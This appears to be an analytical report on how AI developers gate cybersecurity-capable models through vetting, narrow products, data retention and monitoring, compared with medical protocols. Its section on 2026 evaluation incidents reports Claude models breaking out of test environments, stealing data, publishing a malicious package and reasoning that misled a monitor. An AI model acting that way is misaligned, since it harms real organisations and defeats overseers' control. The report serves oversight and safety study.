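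In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI also compares the tiers by how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI chose the requests for their difficulty and danger, so the figures are a poor measure of how much Blue helps with everyday defence. But they suggest that Blue users get far less help with attacks than Red users.

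OpenAI's access rules depend on the model as well as the user. Its strongest general-purpose model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its ordinary safeguards for users with Blue access. Even organisations with Red access need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and they must reach it from a network address registered in advance.

Daybreak users may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI has a partner programme for that purpose. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare use the programme to build OpenAI's cybersecurity capabilities into their own products. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports partnerships with 16 major vendors. Both developers thus let a vetted group use their models fairly freely, while everyone else buys products built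 on them.

These decisions affect competition as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that success in the security business used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in their own decisions, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. The US government's role in Specialized Access is a small step in that direction.

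### Why not vet everyone?

In Pauker and Kassirer's formula, vetting users raises p, the probability that a user is honest, and narrowing the product lowers H, the harm a dishonest user can do. An example with invented numbers shows when each works better.

Suppose 10,000 people want to use a model and 10 of them are attackers. Each honest user gains one unit of benefit, and each attacker does 10,000 units of harm. Vetting stops nine attackers in ten but turns away a tenth of the honest applicants. A narrow product gives honest users only half the benefit but cuts the harm each attacker can do by 99%.

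| Policy | Benefit to honest users | Harm from attackers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 9,990 | 100,000 | −90,010 |
| Vetting, full access | 8,991 | 10,000 | −1,009 |
| Narrow product, no vetting | 4,995 | 1,000 | +3,995 |

In this example, vetted access does more harm than good even if the vetting stops 90% of attackers. It would have to stop about 95% to match the narrow product. Vetting that thorough takes time and expert reviewers, so it makes sense to reserve it for people who would lose most by using a narrow product. A professional tester who has to show that an attack works would get much less than half the benefit from a list of suggested patches, while a company that only wants its code repaired may lose very little.

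The example treats the number of attackers as fixed, but attackers will choose whichever route has the weakest check. A patient, well-funded group could register a company, wait a year, hire two certified testers and do some real work for a client. It could also steal an approved user's login, which vetting doesn't prevent. The physical keys, short-lived API keys and limits on users are there largely to guard against stolen logins. For many of its other security requirements, Anthropic relies on the applicant's own word.

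Vetting can also fail by accident. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and asked those users to reapply.

### How far the ambulance comparison holds

Ambulance services also vet their crews, but mainly for competence. A paramedic could deliberately harm a patient with tenecteplase, but only one patient at a time, and in Queensland the service audits every case. AI developers have to worry at least as much about intent, and they can learn little about it from evidence of skill. A certificate in offensive security shows that someone knows how to break into systems, but a criminal could find the training just as useful. The background checks and client references are more relevant, although they can only show how a person has behaved so far.

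The narrow product, Claude Security, is closer to the way crews use tenecteplase. The protocol fixes the single dose, so the paramedic decides whether to give the drug but has almost no say in how it is given. Claude Security also leaves its user few choices, and it too lets an organisation use something powerful without employing a specialist.

However, the product is less predictable than the drug. According to Anthropic, two scans of the same code can return different results, because the model adapts its analysis each time. The packaging controls what kind of answer the user receives but cannot guarantee that it is right or complete. A trial that counted the flaws found in a few hundred scans would give an average, as the drug trials did, but a particular customer's scan could still find fewer.

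The checks also come at different points. The paramedic completes her checklist before the injection because she cannot take the drug back afterwards. In Claude Security, the main human check comes after the scan, when someone decides whether to accept a patch. That is sensible for honest mistakes, since a scan doesn't change the code and the company can test a patch before using it. But it does nothing to prevent misuse, because an attacker can get what he wants from the finding without accepting a patch.

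The developers also divide specialists from non-specialists less clearly than ambulance services do. Anthropic offers Defense Access to software developers and other employees who regularly do security work, and on its Team plan every user in the organisation gets it. These people can ask Mythos their own questions without proof of training. A paramedic in the same position would have the drug and broad advice on when to use it, but no set dose. Skill matters more at the higher tiers, where the model will help with an attack.

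### What could the water company get?

The technicians at the small water company could apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic considers suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. They could then ask the model whether a suspected flaw in their control system is real. To attack the plant's systems and find out how far an intruder would get, they would need at least Red Team Access. They probably wouldn't qualify, because they have no certified testers, published research or test reports. The company would have to hire a testing firm, which would need its own approval to use the model on a customer's behalf. Under these rules, specialists would do the riskiest work, as they would in a careful ambulance service.

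A narrow product may be safe for non-specialists to use but still exclude many of those who need it most. Claude Security, for example, would be of limited help to technicians at a small utility. Small utilities usually buy their control software, and Claude Security's terms bar customers from scanning code licensed from others unless it forms part of their own codebase, so the software's maker would have to run the scan. The utility would need an Enterprise plan even to scan scripts its technicians had written themselves.

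OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that, after attacks on American water systems, the company offered the affected states and utilities access to Daybreak, technical assistance and up to $1 million in credits. Local teams used this support to check code and system settings, write patches and confirm that they worked while the water kept running. This is OpenAI's own account and gives no count of the flaws found or repaired. The support is closer to remote direction than anything in the standard access terms, because people who knew the model helped local teams who knew the plant.

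### When anyone can download the model

All these arrangements apply only to the developer's own service. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then run it. The developer cannot see these users' requests, refuse them, or cut off someone who turns out to be an attacker. A company that hosts the model for others can set its own rules, but an attacker can avoid them by downloading the weights.

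The developer can therefore act only before release, for instance by training the model so that it never learns a dangerous ability. Shevlane gives a crude early example. OpenAI at first published only the smaller versions of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because it thought they would write less convincing fake news. The smaller versions were weaker overall, so OpenAI held back useful abilities along with the risky ones.

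Even a more precise change may not last, because users with a copy of the model can retrain it to add an ability that its developer deliberately left out. Researchers have tried to prevent this, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or by making the model so sensitive that small alterations ruin its performance. A developer can also release the model only in a compiled form that is hard for people to read, but Shevlane, who calls controlling locally run models "an uphill struggle", warns that a well-motivated attacker might still recover the model.

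A drug manufacturer in the same position would sell a weakened tenecteplase to anyone who asked, with no ambulance crew, written protocol or doctor on the phone, and some buyers might know how to restore the drug's strength.

Open-weight models also limit what the access programmes can achieve. If an attacker can already download a capable model, refusing him a better one prevents only the additional harm it would do. A developer should use that additional harm as H when deciding how strictly to vet, and it shrinks each time a stronger model becomes free to download. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing with this in mind. The company's stated aim was to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had models as capable as Mythos.

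## How much of an operator's situation can the developer see and correct?

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, every prompt and reply passes through them. But a prompt may not reveal who is typing or what the model's commands will do at the other end, so the developer may not see the operator's situation much better than a doctor can over the phone.

### What reaches the developer

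Suppose a technician at the water company asks a model to look for security holes in the plant's control system. The developer receives her request, any files she attaches and the model's replies. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of actions by itself, the developer also receives the commands it issues and whatever the company's systems send back. The developer knows which account made the request and who pays for it. OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse can hold prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as the results of automatic checks.

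Whether the request is safe depends on four other facts, and the developer has only indirect evidence of each.

| | What reaches the developer | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Account, login and billing details | Whether the approved user or a thief has logged in |
| The systems | Descriptions in the prompt, and whatever the model reads as it works | Whether a "test copy" still has a live link to the plant |
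| The purpose | The reason the user gives | The real reason, if it differs |
| The effects | Results that the systems return to the model | Damage elsewhere, or after the session ends |

A doctor supervising by phone at least gets the patient's ECG, but nearly everything the developer receives is either text the operator chose to send or data from systems the operator chose to connect.

The developer sees less when operators reach the model through another company's platform. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that OpenAI may then know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of the request. The developer sees even less under zero data retention, where it keeps no record of prompts and outputs. Its software still processes each request, but nobody can review the request later.

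### Checking one request and checking many

Developers supervise their users in two ways. The faster way is a classifier, a program that sorts requests and replies into permitted and prohibited ones and can block a request immediately. Claude Fable, the generally available version of Anthropic's strongest model, has classifiers for high-risk cybersecurity work and for most biology research. When they block a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In early testing, the latest version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as strong. If they are, and users made similar requests of both versions, more than half of the earlier blocks stopped harmless requests.

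A classifier adds almost no delay, so it avoids the main drawback of the approval call. But it judges each request separately, and a stolen login, for example, produces requests that look ordinary one at a time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in an operation Anthropic described in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

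The second way is to look for patterns over many requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds that the user is an attacker rise from 1:999 to 2:999, a probability of 0.2%. If each further request doubles the odds, ten requests in total raise them to 1,024:999, or about 51%. A developer that discards each request after checking it can't combine this evidence, so its estimate never rises above 0.2%.

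The real gain is smaller, because one person's requests are not independent evidence. An honest security tester sends dozens of suspicious requests in a row as part of her job. Analysing any pattern also requires somebody to keep the records.

### Thirty days of records

Anthropic therefore stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* has required prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The change affected organisations that had zero data retention and wanted the new models, but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

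Anthropic says it has this rule because some misuse becomes visible only across multiple requests, such as repeated attempts to get a prohibited request past the safeguards, or a long espionage campaign. Under the rule, employees can open a conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers can do this, using software that prevents copying, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days, except in rare cases where a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

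Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection requires 30 days. That period looks short for an audit. In August 2026, Anthropic was able to discover that one of its models had entered outside computer systems during a test in January because it still had the transcript. If a customer had been running the model under the 30-day rule, the record would normally have been deleted by the end of February.

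OpenAI has stayed closer to zero data retention but reserves the right to make exceptions. It also keeps ordinary logs for up to 30 days, and customers need approval to have their content excluded. In April 2026, when it introduced a model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, OpenAI warned that access might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention. Under OpenAI's access terms, approval for its current cybersecurity programme does not include zero retention.

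OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It then stores the content in encrypted form and keeps people from reading it unless the law requires them to. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it instead lets its staff read what the classifiers flag. Customers with zero retention are responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

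### What the banks objected to

The 30-day rule made the models hard for banks, hospitals, law firms and other regulated organisations to use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, reports that these customers generally accepted the case for monitoring but had difficulty handing over the data. A firm that lets a new supplier store its records has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many firms must also limit who sees privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or information that could move share prices, and a reviewer at Anthropic is not cleared to see any of these.

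Anthropic developed its response, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen logins and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. If they find something, the alert goes to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read the conversation. Anthropic does not disclose the length of the window, so outsiders cannot judge how well the system would detect misuse that unfolds slowly.

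The system is not yet generally available, but Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). Pogorelec reports that the beta covers Anthropic's own platform and Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. In the meantime, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, and so gave up the analysis across requests that the 30-day rule was meant to allow.

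OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks before Anthropic did. One important difference, described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), is that OpenAI also receives a signal when the system finds a risk. The signal gives the type and severity of the activity but not the conversation, and OpenAI can act on it. The customer investigates using its own records and can share some of them to appeal. By the end of November, zero-retention projects had to set up this system to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity model.

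| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic or in the cloud environment, depending on the platform | In the customer's own cloud account | In the customer's storage, or encrypted in OpenAI's |
| Who reads a flagged conversation | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
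| What the developer learns | What the conversation contains | What the customer reports back | The type and severity of the activity |

### Is this still remote direction?

The classifiers that check single requests still count as remote direction, if a supervisor can be a program. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead reviews past activity and reports anything suspicious to someone inside the customer's organisation. An ambulance service would have a comparable arrangement if the drug's manufacturer supplied software that searched the crews' records for odd cases, and a senior paramedic at the service decided what to do about them.

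Even the developer's share of the oversight can pass to another company. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves its environment.

There are good reasons to prefer a local supervisor. The bank's security officer can find out in a minute whether a colleague had permission to run a scan, while a reviewer at Anthropic may never find out. When each side knows something the other does not, as in the oversight games described earlier, it helps to let the side with the decisive fact decide. This arrangement works best when a login is stolen, because the bank has a strong reason to stop the thief and can ask the employee whether she made the requests.

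The arrangement works less well when the customer's interests differ from everyone else's. A manager may be reluctant to report his own team. If the customer is itself the attacker, perhaps behind a respectable company name, it learns from the alert that somebody has noticed. According to Abdullahi, the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, but such a customer would be unlikely to send an honest report. OpenAI's design works better here because OpenAI gets the signal whether or not the customer cooperates. But OpenAI has to decide whether to cut off an honest customer with little more to go on than a category and a severity level.

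Somebody also has to review the alerts. Suppose the system wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. A bank with 100,000 sessions a day would get 100 false alarms a day and need a team to review them. A water company with 20 sessions a day would get one about every seven weeks, so whoever received it would have almost no practice at judging alerts.

Practice does not guarantee good judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic monitors' correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, which kept those exercises in use longer. If the developer's specialists make this mistake, a customer's staff probably will too.

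Local supervision will mostly go to organisations that can staff it, since it is meant for firms that would otherwise insist on zero data retention. A small water company on an ordinary plan would probably have no agreement for local supervision, so its flagged conversations would still go to Anthropic's reviewers.

### When the tool misjudges where it is

Tenecteplase works the same way whatever the paramedic or doctor believes about the patient, even if they have misread the ECG. An AI agent, however, chooses its next action partly based on what it has been told and what it takes its situation to be. Several incidents in 2026 showed what can happen when an agent misunderstands its situation.

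In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, the one from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

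All four incidents happened during exercises that measure hacking ability. The model had to retrieve a piece of hidden information from a fictional company's computer. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Neither company knew the connection was open until Anthropic's search in July.

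So people made the first mistake, and they passed it on to the models as a statement of fact. The models then made mistakes of their own, which differed from case to case:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and took data from it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept concluding that all this was simulated.
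- An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into a company's systems. It stopped when it realised its mistake.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic's view of this conduct changed within six weeks. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment in September, concluding that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

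The change rests on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and altered the evidence given to them. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

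A false belief explains only part of what happened in the Mythos 5 case. A paramedic who suspects that the patient is bleeding, finds a reason to doubt it and injects anyway has done something worse than make an honest mistake in reading the ECG, and a correct briefing might not have stopped him. Anthropic regards the Mythos 5 case as the most worrying of the four for much the same reason.

The company found no sign in these cases that a model had hidden its actions, worked with other models or pursued a goal beyond its task, but this may not be true of every test. In a separate incident in July, Mythos 5 created fake identities to submit malicious code after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged this behaviour severe.

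These cases may apply less to ordinary operators. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack, and the tested models lacked the classifiers that protect its public products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But approved security testers do tell the model to carry out attacks, and they get Mythos 5 without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic is drafting further rules for partners in that position.

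### Which observations would have helped?

An agent is easier to supervise than a drug in one respect, because a developer can stop an agent between any two steps, while nobody can take back an injection. Each run in these incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was plenty of time to intervene if anyone had been watching.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out a framework for handing tasks to AI agents and people, and distinguishes between continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. For these exercises, Anthropic had mostly relied on periodic monitoring, running automatic reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. These reviews missed the break-ins, and could only have revealed them once they were over. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed them either.

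An event-triggered check would have taken little effort and would probably have been enough, because internet access is a yes-or-no fact and a program can raise an alarm the first time the test computer connects. Anthropic now has a classifier that monitors for internet access and attempts to escape. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also wants its partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every exercise, which would have caught the mistake before the model did anything.

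Continuous monitoring of the model's actions would also have worked. When Anthropic tested its current monitors on the old transcripts, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. These tests used known cases, and monitors built with those cases in mind should do well on them.

Anthropic also tried monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the event and look for recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In thrombolysis, the drug cannot influence the doctor's assessment in this way.

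New Zealand requires paramedics to read the ECG before the computer's interpretation. A monitor should probably work in the same order, judging the network records first and reading the agent's explanation afterwards, if at all. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the system outputs from the incident without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

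### Writing the protocol for an agent

Monitoring catches an agent that has already gone wrong, but the incidents also suggest how to write instructions that are less likely to mislead it. None of the prompts said which systems the model was allowed to touch, and Opus 4.7 acted as if it could touch anything within reach. This is an example of what Tomašev and colleagues call a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that someone carries out without scrutiny. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context and to question it or ask a person to confirm. They also argue for tighter control over irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database.

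Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt and to give the monitor the same list. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of the earlier "You do not have internet access". This small change is sensible because a misconfigured environment can make the old sentence false, which can lead the model to treat whatever it finds as simulated. The instruction still applies in that case. Ambulance protocols already forbid paramedics to inject a patient who has bled into the brain, rather than assuming they will never meet one.

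Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for a workaround. Ordinary operators find this harder to confirm. They usually ask for help because they do not know whether the problem can be solved.

At the water company, the most important thing to check is whether the test copy of the control system still has a live link to the pumps. The technician can inspect the connections before the scan, and she can tell the model to leave the pumps alone in case she has missed a live one. The developer has only her word that the system is a test copy. Its classifiers may block a dangerous command, but a command to open a valve can look the same whether the valve is simulated or real.

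## How well do non-specialists perform with AI under a protocol?

If the developer has only the technician's word for what her system is connected to, a lot depends on how well she does her part. The best evidence on how non-specialists perform with AI comes from medicine, where results range from very good to no better than without AI. Much of the difference seems to come from how much of the task the protocol fixes in advance.

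### A photograph of the eye

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices. Medical societies recommend a yearly check for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, more than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, and vision loss is a bigger problem where specialists are scarce.

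With an autonomous screening system, a member of a family doctor's staff photographs the patient's eyes and a program analyzes the pictures. If the pictures are good enough, the result is either a referral to an eye doctor or a repeat screening in a year. The staff member does not have to interpret the pictures, whereas a paramedic has to read the ECG.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, published in 2018, tested the first such system on 900 people with diabetes in primary care clinics. The operators had never photographed eyes and took a four-hour course. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a retinal scan of the same patients. A specialist reading centre graded these images, and its grades served as the correct answers.

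The system found 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The investigators had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. The staff got images that the system could read from 96.1% of patients.

About 24% of the patients had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the system would refer 208 of the 238 with the disease and miss the other 30. It would also refer about 71 people who did not need it. Both mistakes usually do little harm, because a needless referral wastes an appointment and a missed patient should be photographed again a year later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system based on these results.

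Larger studies have found similar or better accuracy. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, ran another program on stored pictures from 101,710 visits to 404 clinics. The program identified 91.3% of the patients who needed referral and cleared 91.1% of the rest. Several of these researchers worked for the program's maker, but a study of 30,405 screening visits in England, cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, found a detection rate of 95.7% for the same program.

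The main practical benefit may be that more people get their eyes examined. In the ACCESS trial, every young person with diabetes who was offered an AI eye exam completed it, while 22% of those given the usual referral to an eye doctor completed an exam.

Poor images have caused more trouble in some clinics than in the American trial. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, followed nurses in Thailand who used a Google system. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because some nurses had to work in rooms they could not darken. The program's rule was to refer these patients to a specialist, which for some meant a long journey. The rule is safe, but it reduces the amount of work the system saves.

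A change of camera can also change the result. One maker has paired its program with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the company's separate study of this combination at eight American practices in 2023, designed with advice from the FDA. Rival products go through their own trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a single product, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Each study's evidence for eye screening therefore applies to one program with one camera, and makers have been willing to collect new evidence when either changes.

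*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that taking the specialist out of the process deprives the system of regular corrections. If a clinic sends only positive cases to an eye doctor, it will learn about false alarms but seldom about the patients it missed.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. They see patients with nearly any complaint, so nobody could reduce their job to looking at one picture and choosing between two answers.

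Penda first built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records, but *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that these rules could not handle the variety of cases a clinician sees in a day. Penda then tried an early assistant based on a language model, and found that the assistant had to offer advice at the right moments without giving clinicians too many warnings.

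The version in the study, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It ran in the background and checked the record at fixed points in the visit, such as when the clinician entered a diagnosis or a treatment. A green light meant no concern, and a yellow light meant advice that the clinician could ignore. A red light meant a possible safety problem that the clinician had to review before continuing, but the clinician still made every decision.

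The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 ordinary clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is a real improvement, but about five in six errors remained. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

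OpenAI staff helped write the study, which is a reason for caution. The reviewers also worked from the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

The gain also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. Errors fell much more clearly after managers started coaching clinicians and tracking whether they acted on red warnings. Without this support, the same model would probably have a smaller effect.

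A current model would presumably give better advice than GPT-4o, but the clinician would still have to examine the patient, type in the findings and decide whether to accept the warning. A stronger model improves those steps only indirectly.

### When members of the public ask the questions

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how people use chatbots for medical decisions when no trained person or protocol is involved. They gave each of 1,298 British adults one of ten written medical scenarios to act out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used their usual method, which for most was an internet search.

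| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than those without on the choice of action, and they did worse at naming a condition.

The transcripts show some of the reasons. Users often left out important symptoms. The chatbots frequently suggested a relevant condition at some point, but mixed it with wrong ones, and users did not know which to pick. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

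These participants were acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. Today's models are also far more capable than the 2024 models tested. Better medical knowledge should help with choosing what to do, which the chatbots on their own got right only about half the time. It would help much less with naming conditions, because the older models already got 95% right when they had all the facts. To come closer to that figure with real users, a chatbot would have to question them better, as a good doctor does, and end with one clear instruction.

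Bean and colleagues also used a language model to simulate the patient, and it did better than the human participants. Tests with simulated users would therefore have made the chatbots look safer than they were. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for similar reasons that passing a medical exam no longer shows a model is ready to practise. It wants common standards for readiness, with tests for risks such as invented facts and a tendency to agree with the user.

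### Utah lets the AI take the crew's place

In Utah, AI systems now collect the facts and apply the protocol under doctors' supervision, as paramedics do in prehospital thrombolysis. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has approved several such pilots under temporary legal waivers.

The oldest, run by Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. The patient proves who he is through an identity service and photographs his pill bottle or label. The system matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal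 for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

This interview avoids much of what went wrong in the Oxford trial because the patient does not have to know which facts matter. He may still forget them or answer untruthfully.

The agreement listed 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and asthma. It allows no controlled substances, new prescriptions or changes of dose. Someone else has therefore already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment, and the system only has to check whether anything has changed.

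All the pilots start with doctors checking every case before the prescription goes out, and relax the checks in stages.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Checked before sending | Checked afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | First 250 patients, under the original terms | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | Renew drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
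| Nolla Health | Prescribe acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | A stage covering 500 patients | A regular sample |

The state has tightened Doctronic's first stage. Doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to the next stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The change is sensible because 250 uneventful renewals of hay fever tablets would not show that renewals of blood thinners are safe.

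Nolla's system comes closer to the paramedic's job, because it assesses a new patient and starts a treatment. It works from photographs of the face and structured questions, and can choose only from approved topical treatments. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. For early cases, the state's published rules require two independent Utah-licensed doctors to approve every prescription, although ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one. To reach the next stage, the system must agree with its reviewers at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and must never miss a condition that requires it to stop.

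### What the early results can show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the program's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors thought renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the system declined to renew, doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise found it too cautious.

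For every 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and both doctors would question about 22. Of the 280 requests that the system passed on, about 87 could have been renewed.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no disagreements that Doctronic rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". But outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system, and the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit to patients.

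The figures are encouraging, but they come from Doctronic's own doctors. The 97% is also lenient, because a renewal counts as appropriate if either doctor accepts it. A second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, but apparently not those the first had accepted, some of which may also have been mistakes. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

A few hundred cases are also too few to rule out rare but serious harm. If one renewal in 200 caused serious harm, there would still be a 29% chance that none of the first 250 did.

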